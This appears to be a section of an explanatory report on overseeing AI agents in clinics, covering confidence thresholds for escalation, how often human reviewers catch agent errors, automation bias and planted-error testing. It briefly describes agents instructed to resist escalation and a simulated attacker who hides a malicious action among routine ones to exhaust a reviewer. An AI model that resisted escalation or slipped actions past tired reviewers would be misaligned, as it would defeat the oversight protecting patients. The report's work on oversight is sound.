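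Coarse confidence values can also increase the amount of human review a system needs, even when its signal is good. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were both 66.4% accurate, and Qwen's confidence separated right from wrong answers better. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of its cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the reliability target by 11 points, so a clinic would review more cases than its target required. Before buying an agent, a clinic should check how its confidence values are spread. If the agent reports 100% confidence on 70% of renewals, the clinic could split that group using a fact from the chart, such as the number of medicines, and test the combined signal.

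The researchers also had to add a safety margin, requiring a development score five points above the target (81% for a target of 76%). The threshold that sends the fewest cases to a human while just reaching the target on the development half often does so partly by luck. To qualify, the lower bound of its score must then also clear the target, and that bound was typically about three points below the estimate. Across all 16 systems and 31 targets, 95% of the arrangements qualified with the margin and only 46% without it.

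The 95% is somewhat inflated, because an arrangement that reviews every case automatically passes at these targets. Its reliability is the assumed 90%, with no uncertainty. The five-point margin also can't be used by a clinic with a target of 99%, because it would require a score of 104%. Such a clinic could require 99.5% on the development half, but it would need far more than 375 cases to tell 99.5% from 99%.

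Newer models have appeared since the study, so its rankings are out of date. Its targets were also far below what a clinic would accept for medicines, but the procedure can still be used.

### The assumed reviewer

No system in the study could exceed 90% reliability, because *R* is a weighted average of *a* and *h*, *h* was assumed to be 90% for reviewed cases, and *a* stayed below 90% at every threshold. This limit came from the assumption about human reviewers and would have applied to any agent whose unreviewed work was less than 90% reliable.

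Chatrath and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other assumptions. The table shows averages over all 16 systems and over targets up to 85%, the highest they tried.

| Assumed success rate of reviewed cases (*h*) | Average share of cases reviewed | Highest target met without reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53.0% | 85% or more |
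| 95% | 44.6% | 85% or more |
| 100% | 38.9% | 85% or more |

With the same agents and cases, raising *h* from 80% to 100% roughly halves the review work. Better reviewers therefore both save time and prevent errors, since the clinic can let more cases through without review when it can trust reviewers to handle the rest.

*h* matters even more for a clinic with a high target. Suppose the agent handles 80% of renewals alone and gets 99.5% of them right. If the pharmacist gets 97% of the escalated renewals right, *R* is 0.8 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 99.0%. If the pharmacist gets 90% right, *R* is 97.6%, with more than twice as many errors.

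A clinic has to measure *h* on escalated cases, as part of testing its reviewers. It can't use its staff's general record, because the threshold selects the difficult renewals, and a pharmacist who is right on 98% of ordinary ones may do much worse on those. *h* also differs from the detection rate, because it includes cases the agent already got right. If the agent is right on 60% of the escalated cases, and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors without overturning any correct answers, *h* is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92%.

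Until then, a clinic can use READY's break-even value as a substitute. This is the lowest *h* at which a frozen arrangement would still qualify. It was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.6-Luna it was 89.0%, so a reviewer only slightly worse than assumed would have disqualified that arrangement. If two arrangements qualify, a clinic that hasn't tested its pharmacist should prefer the one with the lower break-even value.

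### Limiting errors in unreviewed cases

*R* can be high even when many unreviewed answers are wrong. At Sonnet 5's qualifying threshold, about one in six of its unreviewed answers was wrong, but the assumed reviewers raised the average. A pharmacist's good work on one patient's renewal doesn't help a patient whose renewal nobody checked, so the clinic should set a separate limit on the error rate among unreviewed cases.

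Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, developed a method for limiting the error rate among answers released without human review. In their test, one model answered questions about companies' financial reports, and a second model scored each answer from 0 to 1 and gave feedback. The first model could revise its answer up to ten times. The software released an answer once its score reached a threshold and sent the question to a human if none did. The researchers required that at most 5% of released answers be wrong, and designed the method to have at most a 10% chance of approving a rule that breaks this limit.

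They repeated the calibration 30 times for each amount of evidence. With 1,000 graded answers, the method released 2.5% of new questions on average, because in 27 of the 30 repetitions it had too little evidence to release anything. With 5,000 graded answers, it released 24.2%, and 29 of the 30 repetitions approved the same rule. The models were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the amount of evidence. An agent may therefore be good enough to work unreviewed long before the clinic has enough graded answers to show it.

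Agreement between the two models was a poor substitute for human grading. The researchers also tried releasing an answer without human grading whenever the second model gave it a high score several times in a row. At thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, this released 77% to 87% of the answers, but 5.7% to 8.2% of them were wrong. When the researchers required repeated perfect scores, the method released at most 1.3% of the answers.

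The researchers tested three thresholds at once and used most of the 5,000 grades on the two looser ones, which released far more answers but never qualified. A clinic that already expects to need a strict threshold can concentrate its grading there. If it tests several, it has to demand stronger evidence for each, as Cho and Sun do, because testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance.

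The number of graded cases needed also depends on how far the agent's error rate is below the limit. In simulations, Cho and Sun needed about 600 graded answers when the true error rate was five points below the limit, and 16,300 when it was one point below. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. If a clinic's agent only just meets the limit, improving the agent may take less work than continuing to grade.

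The approved rule released answers to 250 of 1,000 new questions, and three were wrong. That error rate of 1.2% is well under 5%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be about 3%. The grades came from benchmark answers and software, and a researcher examined ambiguous cases, so the study doesn't show how consistently practising experts would grade.

### Confidence and risk as signals

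Confidence measures how likely the agent is to be wrong, but not how much harm an error would do. If an agent is 97% sure of both a reminder and a warfarin dose, the two shouldn't get the same oversight. A clinic could route cases to a human based on risk instead of confidence.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system that reports risk and confidence separately. AI agents check medical cases in three tiers, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each agent gives a risk level (low, medium, high or critical), a confidence score, its reasoning, and a recommendation on whether to escalate. The next tier can accept the case or send it back, and the system can also request human review.

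The median confidence of the system's agents was higher in the cases where it requested human review than in those where it didn't. The system rated most cases with confidence above about 0.90 as high or critical risk. A rule that escalated only low-confidence cases would have let many of these high-risk cases go through without human review.

The result is not that surprising, because the confidence score measures how sure an agent is of its risk rating, and an agent that is 95% sure a case is critical has good reason to call a doctor. READY's score instead measures how sure an agent is that its answer is right. A clinic that collects "confidence" from its agent should specify which it means, because a high value calls for escalation with the first score and release with the second. Kim and colleagues also don't report how many requests the medians are based on, and they used models from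 2024 and 2025.

Doctors' feedback improved the system's answers in their small study. The system got eight of 20 triage scenarios right alone and 12 right with feedback, which didn't make any correct answer wrong. Six doctors working without the system averaged 51.8%. Twenty scenarios are too few to estimate *h*, and they tested ethical choices about who should get treatment, which is quite different from checking a renewal.

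Risk ratings can also be unreliable when they come from the agent. When Kim and colleagues added agents instructed to favour low-risk ratings and resist escalation, the system became less safe as the number of those agents grew. An agent without those instructions could also rate a dangerous renewal as low-risk if it misread a kidney result. The higher tiers also turned away 15% of the cases from the first tier and 30% of those from the second. This saves effort, but a wrong refusal can keep a dangerous case from reaching a human. The clinic should therefore base risk ratings on things the agent can't misjudge, such as the action class, the drug, and the patient's age.

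The READY study supports using such facts alongside confidence. Chatrath and colleagues tested a rule that sent every "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous" answer to review, whatever its confidence, and applied a confidence threshold to the rest. The rule needed review on 48.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone, although the researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Answers of "medically ambiguous" were right only 34% of the time, while the systems' average confidence in them was 80%. Confidence still helped to identify errors within each type of answer, so the researchers concluded that using both would work better than using either alone.

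*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule that combines confidence with risk. The agent escalates to a human if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the action's cost exceeds a spending limit. Because any one condition is enough, the agent escalates irreversible or over-limit actions even when it is confident of success.

This doesn't change how the clinic supervises dose changes and reminders. Threshold escalation is most useful for the classes in between, such as renewals at an unchanged dose, where reviewing every case takes too much time but reviewing none is too dangerous. For renewals, the clinic first checks the chart for warning signs, then applies a threshold to the remaining cases. It can use READY's procedure to test the whole rule at once, provided it settles the rule before looking at the held-out cases.

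### When a human steps in midway

All the thresholds in the READY study apply to finished work. If a pharmacist steps in halfway, for example when the agent finds two conflicting doses and asks which is current, saved runs are not enough to choose a threshold. To learn whether the agent should ask when its confidence falls below 80% or below 90%, the clinic has to run it with each threshold.

The clinic needs 300 runs to compare ten thresholds on 300 finished renewals. If the pharmacist steps in midway, the clinic may need up to 3,000 runs, with a pharmacist available for each. Chatrath and colleagues describe how their method would extend to this situation, with the same target and held-out test, but they haven't tested it there.

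Cho and Sun had a similar problem in a system with no human in the middle. A stricter threshold makes the first model revise its answer more often, so it may finally release a different answer, and a grade collected at one threshold generally doesn't apply at another. They therefore assigned each test case at random to a single threshold and ran it only at that one. A clinic could do the same with live cases, but it should compare only two or three thresholds, because dividing 300 renewals among ten would leave 30 for each, which is too few to establish much.

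Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, studied what makes a midway handoff worthwhile. They recorded agents doing tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent operates through text. They then replayed each recording up to a decision point and tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting, so they could compare the results of each choice from the same position.

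At points where a learned score put the risk of failure above 0.7, handing over to a human was the best option 46% of the time and quitting was best 48%. The score could not be used to tell these cases apart because it predicted only what would happen if the agent carried on. Cutting the calibration error of the agents' confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 did not improve the decisions based on that confidence.

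When the researchers trained the same kind of model to predict how well things would go after a handover, instead of whether the agent would fail, the average loss compared with the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with the stronger model GPT-5.4 taking over, a controller trained on handover outcomes handed over in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%. A controller that escalated on predicted failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%.

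The agents were small, older models in a toy household environment, the stronger colleague was another AI model, and the gains were small on two tests of reasoning. The distinction still applies in a clinic. Suppose the agent is equally unsure about two prescription renewals. In the first, two notes disagree about the dose, and the pharmacist can settle it with a phone call. In the second, nobody has tested the patient's kidneys for two years, so the pharmacist can't decide either. The first should go to the pharmacist and the second to whoever books blood tests.

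A clinic can try out each option on invented patients in a test copy of its record system, but it can't replay a real patient's care. For live work, it is simpler to have the agent finish its proposal before anyone decides whether to review it, so that saved runs remain valid. If the agent has to ask questions partway, the clinic should choose one arrangement, including who answers and how fast, and test it live on fresh cases before relying on it.

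## Testing whether human reviewers catch the agent's errors

The READY study assumed that human reviewers get 90% of their cases right. Researchers who plant known mistakes in people's work and count how many are caught usually find much lower rates. A pharmacist who approves renewals also makes errors, and the clinic has to measure how often before it can work out how reliable the pharmacist and agent are together.

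### Confident reviewers who miss errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail and a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

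The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. Asking a pharmacist "are you sure?" after each approval would therefore give the clinic very little information about whether the pharmacist had missed an error.

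Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could expose the defect, and in five of these they misread it. In one task, the agent's code for a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, if a patient's kidneys have got worse since the previous prescription, a pharmacist needs the latest blood test to see that the dose is now too high. Checking that the renewal matches the previous prescription would not show this.

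Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent on the repair, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more. Fix rates for silent defects rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

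The success rate also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the 39% is specific to these defects. The tasks were short and the stakes low, and one participant admitted trying less hard for that reason. Trained pharmacists may do better on renewals, but the clinic can't assume they will.

### Better displays

One remedy is to show reviewers more clearly what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and logs its steps.

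The researchers began with the existing log. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find. The agent did this in six attempts, and only three of the participants noticed.

They then compared three ways of summarising the log. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without the details where the mistakes are. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks.

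In the final study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the log and highlighted the evidence for each item. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when the participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
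| Average confidence when the participant accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy differed between the displays by two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. A study this small could easily miss a modest improvement, but a clinic that bought such a display because it made reviews faster and staff more confident could end up with the same number of errors.

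### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Automation bias also affects doctors who know about it. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered a randomised trial of how physicians use ChatGPT in diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the results. The researchers gave six invented cases to 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

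The comparison group had good advice, so part of the gap could be the benefit of good advice rather than the damage from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that separates the two effects. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without any. The review also reports that people defer to the machine more when its output is harder to check, and that showing the AI's reasons doesn't consistently help.

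Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' share fell from 82% to 46%. These figures don't carry over directly to real agents, because the AI was simulated and few clinics would keep an agent that was wrong 30% of the time. But the radiologists followed many wrong suggestions even though errors were frequent enough to notice.

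An independent warning seems to help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families. Three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. The physicians who saw the accuracy and ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The average doesn't show how physicians did when a wrong recommendation was rated green, the case a clinic should worry about most.

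Reviewing an agent's finished work is more like editing than diagnosis. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Human review can do much better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One plausible reason is that reviewers expect to find errors when they are that common.

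### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have reported it since the early 2000s in visual-search experiments, including tasks based on radiology and airport baggage screening.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As that proportion rose, they missed cancerous cells less often but raised more false alarms. When a target is rare, people who are unsure tend to answer "no".

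A more accurate agent can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Suppose an agent gets 2% of prescription renewals wrong and the pharmacist catches 80% of the errors. Of the 20 errors in 1,000 renewals, four get through. After an update, the agent gets only 1% wrong, but the pharmacist, who now rarely sees an error, catches half of them. Five of the ten errors get through, so the process is slightly less safe than before.

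Nobody has shown that the drop would be that large for pharmacists. The students weren't clinicians, and the experiment is weak evidence about error rates of 1% or less, where the effect could be stronger. When Dissanayake and colleagues studied people working with an agent, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the finding is tentative, but it suggests that vigilance can fade after a single success.

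Weapons are rare in airport baggage, so software inserts images of them into X-ray pictures of real bags, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that the threat was artificial. This measures the screener's performance and makes threats appear more often.

Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea with 290 users of a medical image-labelling app. Users got feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the other images throughout. When they also made up 20% of the feedback images, users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. Raising the share in the feedback images to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. Planted errors can therefore improve detection, but the detection rate a clinic measures while planting them is probably higher than it would be without them.

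### How much one reviewer can check

Long queues may have a similar effect. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 cases, reliability falls to 60% by the 45th.

The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, which Turan labelled by hand as safe, needing approval, or forbidden. An AI system scored each action's risk, and actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 cases, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72% of the actions for review.

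The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. The number of dangerous actions that got through was also high because the set contained unusually hard cases. No people took part, so a clinic can't use the simulation to determine how many renewals a pharmacist can review in a day. It does suggest measuring whether the detection rate falls later in the queue.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones. With a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. A rush of refill requests before a public holiday could also exhaust a clinic's pharmacist, even without an attacker.

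### Planting errors in the review queue

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests a test for approval fatigue. The organisation periodically inserts incorrect proposed actions into the reviewer's queue, intercepts them before they take effect, and counts how many the reviewer catches. The proposal is a working draft for banks and includes no results, but a clinic could run the same test on renewals.

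The agent's own mistakes from earlier testing are the best source of errors for the test. The clinic can add invented ones to cover wrong doses, missed interactions, and omissions, such as failing to mention an overdue kidney test. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) offers a useful design, although it tested AI systems that review scientific papers. The researchers made four copies of each paper, left one unaltered to measure false alarms, and put four errors of different types in each of the others. They varied the errors from subtle to blatant and spread them across copies because real papers seldom contain many.

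Two pharmacists who aren't being tested should agree that each planted error is an error. If experts dispute whether a renewal is wrong, a pharmacist who approves it hasn't clearly missed anything. Turan found disagreement among three AI personas, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, that rated the risk of the same 125 actions. The pragmatic persona rated 87 actions as safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers may agree more or less than these personas.

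**Preventing harm.** The planted renewals should belong to invented patients, so that no real patient waits for a decision or receives the wrong drug. The software should also block every planted renewal from reaching the pharmacy, even if the reviewer approves it. The clinic should test this block before any reviewer sees the cases. If one safeguard fails, the other still keeps a dangerous prescription from reaching a patient.

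The clinic can test whether the pharmacist catches a smaller share of errors when they are rarer by planting errors at two frequencies. If the pharmacist reviews 100 renewals a day, collecting 60 planted errors takes six working days when 10% of the queue is planted and 30 when 2% is. If detection falls at 2%, the clinic should plan on that lower detection rate or something below it, since the agent's real errors may be rarer still. Planting errors at 0.5% would be closer to real conditions but would take 120 working days.

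**Recording what reviewers do.** The clinic should record more than the number of catches.

| Record | Why it matters | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors stopped | Gives the detection rate | The lower bound is below what the action class needs |
| Correct renewals rejected | Patients wait, and prescribers do needless work | Rejections rise but detection doesn't |
| Time from opening to approval | Shows whether the reviewer could have read the record | Most approvals take a few seconds |
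| Edits and rejections of real renewals | A careful reviewer will sometimes change something | None for weeks, although testing found errors |
| Position in the day's queue | Shows the effect of fatigue | More errors get through late in the day |

Reviewers can reject more correct outputs than wrong ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If the agent makes ten errors in 1,000 renewals, a pharmacist with the same false-alarm rate would reject 99 correct renewals.

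The clinic should count an error as caught only if the reviewer stops the action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants recognised four defects but did not fix them. The *EduPanel* experts agreed less with planted errors than with correct outputs, but often left their own ratings unchanged.

Keystrokes and mouse movements are poor substitutes for these records. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent more of their time not typing when they fixed a silent defect (62%) than when they missed one (43%), probably because they were reading or thinking.

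Hsu and colleagues conclude that if the records show reviewers approving by reflex, the organisation should classify the agent by how it operates in practice, as one that handles whole tasks and asks for help only when needed, whatever its settings require. The clinic would then count renewals "reviewed before the action" as largely unreviewed, and the agent's own error rate would have to be low enough to justify that.

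### Interpreting 48 catches out of 60

Suppose the clinic plants 60 errors among its renewals over six weeks, and the pharmacist stops 48. The observed detection rate is 80%, but the lower confidence bound is just under 70%. If the agent gets 1% of renewals wrong, 1,000 renewals contain ten errors, of which two get through at a detection rate of 80% and three at 70%. The clinic should plan for three. For the lower bound to reach 80%, the pharmacist would have to stop 54 of the 60 planted errors.

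The overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness in catching one type of error. Suppose the 60 errors were split evenly among wrong doses, drug interactions and omissions, and the pharmacist stopped all 20 wrong doses, 18 of the interactions and 10 of the omissions. The detection rate for omissions is only 50%, with a lower bound of about 30%. If half the agent's real errors are omissions, and the rest are split evenly between doses and interactions, the expected detection rate is 72.5% instead of 80%. The clinic can get the real mix of errors from its tests of the agent.

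Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. If five pharmacists each see 12 planted errors, a pharmacist who stops all 12 has a lower bound of only 78% on their catch rate. The clinic can pool the results to judge the arrangement as a whole, but it shouldn't rank its staff on 12 cases each. The pooled rate, combined with how often the agent is right on the cases it escalates, can replace READY's assumed 90%. If the pharmacists see only difficult cases, the planted errors have to be in difficult cases too.

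Planted errors may also differ from real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten scientific papers to test AI reviewers, describes this as its most important limitation. Seven of the errors escaped every system, and all the systems had trouble with omissions. A clinic that plants mostly obvious errors will overestimate its pharmacist's ability to catch real ones. When a real error comes to light, for example through a call from a pharmacy, the clinic should check whether someone approved it and add a similar case to its collection.

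### Trust and time

Staff may reasonably object to being tested in secret, and reviewing renewals for invented patients takes time away from real ones. The time is fairly easy to justify, because measuring detection on real errors would take much longer. At two minutes each, 60 planted renewals take the pharmacist two hours, plus the work of preparing them. If the agent's error rate is 1%, an independent panel would have to judge about 6,000 renewals to find 60 real errors, which would take one reader 200 hours.

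The damage to trust is harder to estimate. Reviewers who keep finding planted errors may conclude that the agent is worse than it is and start rejecting good renewals, much as users in Epping and colleagues' study raised more false alarms. They may also hide their mistakes or rush through other work if a manager uses the results against them. The clinic should tell staff that it plants errors, but not which cases contain them, and reveal each one soon after the decision. It should use the results to change the arrangement, not to discipline people.

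Revealing planted errors quickly may keep reviewers alert, so a clinic that stops planting them after a good result should expect detection to fall below the measured rate. Continuing at a low rate, such as one or two cases a day, is probably worthwhile for renewals and dose changes, but not for routine bookings, where mistakes are easy to undo.

### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

A low detection rate can have several causes. In an *npj Digital Medicine* commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that involving a clinician isn't enough to make oversight meaningful. They set out four conditions that the clinic can use to look for the cause.

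- **Knowledge of the system.** The pharmacist needs to know where the agent tends to fail, for example that it sometimes overlooks recent hospital letters. The clinic can show its reviewers the errors from its own tests.
- **Time to assess the output.** Nine seconds is not enough to open a record and check a kidney result. If detection is much better when the same pharmacist has a shorter queue, time is probably the problem.
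- **Authority to challenge the recommendation.** A pharmacist who has to justify every rejection to a manager, but no approvals, will learn to approve.
- **Practical ability to intervene.** The renewal must still be stoppable when the pharmacist rejects it. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* goes further and asks that clinicians also be able to suspend or reverse a decision's consequences. A planted error can test the first part, by showing whether a rejected renewal really stays out of the pharmacy's system.

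According to *Beyond Automation*, a process with a human in the loop may remain "substantively machine-led" without such conditions. Meeting them doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could take as long as they needed, edit the code and reject the agent's work, but they missed 61% of the silent defects.

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue more broadly in *Who's really in the loop?* (*The Lancet*, 2026) that human review of medical AI works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection, partly because a single, supposedly neutral reviewer can't see harms that fall on particular groups of patients. Planted errors can't reveal a pattern spread across hundreds of decisions that each look correct. The clinic can plant cases for patients of different ages, languages and levels of illness, but it also has to compare the agent's decisions across those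 groups.

### When reviewers miss too many errors

If the pharmacist stops only 48 of 60 planted errors and the clinic needs 54, asking the pharmacist to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. The right fix depends on why the errors got through.

**Fewer and better-chosen cases.** If the pharmacist catches a smaller share of errors late in the queue, the clinic can limit the number of cases reviewed each day and use a better routing signal to choose them. This won't help if the pharmacist does no better with a short queue. The clinic must also count the errors in the cases it no longer reviews. Suppose 1,000 renewals contain ten errors, and the pharmacist catches six when reviewing them all. If a shorter queue contains eight of the errors and the pharmacist's detection rate rises to 90%, the pharmacist catches about seven. If it contains only five, the pharmacist can catch at most five,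 fewer than when reviewing every case.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, knowledge of programming predicted whether reviewers caught errors, but experience with AI agents didn't. A clinic choosing a different reviewer should therefore prioritize knowledge of the medicine over knowledge of the software, and run the same test on the new reviewer. A pharmacist may miss omissions that a physician would notice because they depend on the diagnosis.

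Adding reviewers doesn't always help. Epping and colleagues found that when cancerous cells made up 10% of the images, a majority vote missed more of them as the number of voters grew. Each student caught about 49%, so three voting independently would catch slightly less, about 48%. If the clinic adds a second reader, it should let either one stop a renewal. Two readers who each catch 49% would together catch about 74% if their misses were independent. The misses probably aren't independent, because both readers see the same rare errors and the same persuasive summary. Letting either reader object also produces more false rejections.

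The second reader could also be an AI system, but such systems are weak at detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested AI systems that check clinical notes for missing information and tried five kinds of fix, including more votes and different instructions. None made detection good enough to use. Fixed rules are better at finding some of these errors. For example, software can hold any renewal of a kidney-sensitive drug if the patient has not had a kidney test in the past year.

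If none of this raises the detection rate to what the class needs, and the agent isn't reliable enough alone, the clinic should stop using the agent for that class. The pharmacist then decides each renewal without seeing a proposal that might be wrong. The clinic may lose less time than it expects. If a pharmacist needs four minutes to check a renewal properly and four minutes to do it from scratch, the agent was saving time only when the pharmacist didn't check properly.

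## Deciding which clinician reviews, and when: evidence from trials

When a clinic tests its own pharmacist, it measures one arrangement, in which a particular reviewer checks at a particular moment. Three studies offer evidence about other arrangements. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), physicians reviewed an AI system's consultations after they ended but before any advice reached the patient. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a physician watched each conversation and could stop it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial in which software scored mammograms (breast X-rays) and the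 score determined how many radiologists read them.

| Study | What people reviewed | Reviewers | Moment of review | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vedadi and colleagues | Notes and draft messages from 60 acted scenarios | Primary-care physicians | After the conversation, before any advice | Human clinicians taking the history, under the same review |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Conversations with 100 real patients | Internists | During the conversation and just after it | None |
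| Gommers and colleagues | Mammograms of 105,915 women | One or two breast radiologists | Before the woman got her result | Two radiologists for every mammogram |

Only MASAI randomly assigned people to different amounts of human review. The other two studies can show that a review arrangement is workable, but not whether live review is safer than delayed review.

### Review after the conversation, before any advice

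AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is Google's research system for medical conversations. Vedadi and colleagues built a "guardrailed" version that asks patients about their symptoms and history but may not give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second program checks every reply before the patient sees it and makes up to three attempts to remove any such advice. When AMIE has enough information, it ends the conversation, writes a case note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

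A physician then opens the note and the draft message beside the full transcript. After any edits, the physician either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no medical advice before this review, so the physician doesn't have to be available while the patient is typing.

In the trial, actors played each of 60 scenarios once with AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary-care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a physician's supervision. Like AMIE, both human groups had to withhold advice and write a note. Another 20 primary-care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, oversaw the cases without knowing who had talked to the patient. Independent physicians rated the results, and an AI system scored the diagnoses and plans against the scenarios' answers.

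| Measure | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Recommended next steps that the plan covered | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

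The overseers accepted AMIE's draft in 56 of the 60 scenarios, but the independent physicians thought the overseer had made the right decision in only 30. In 26, they thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the other four, they thought there was too little information. The overseers' edits made AMIE's diagnoses more appropriate in four scenarios and less appropriate in 13.

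Vedadi and colleagues suggest several explanations. AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so a change was more likely to make them worse. The overseers' edits also tended to weaken AMIE's choice of investigations, which was one of its strengths, while improving its follow-up advice. The overseers had no training for the task, and they and the raters may have had different clinical settings in mind. The overseers did consistently correct details that AMIE had invented or got wrong, probably because they could check the transcript.

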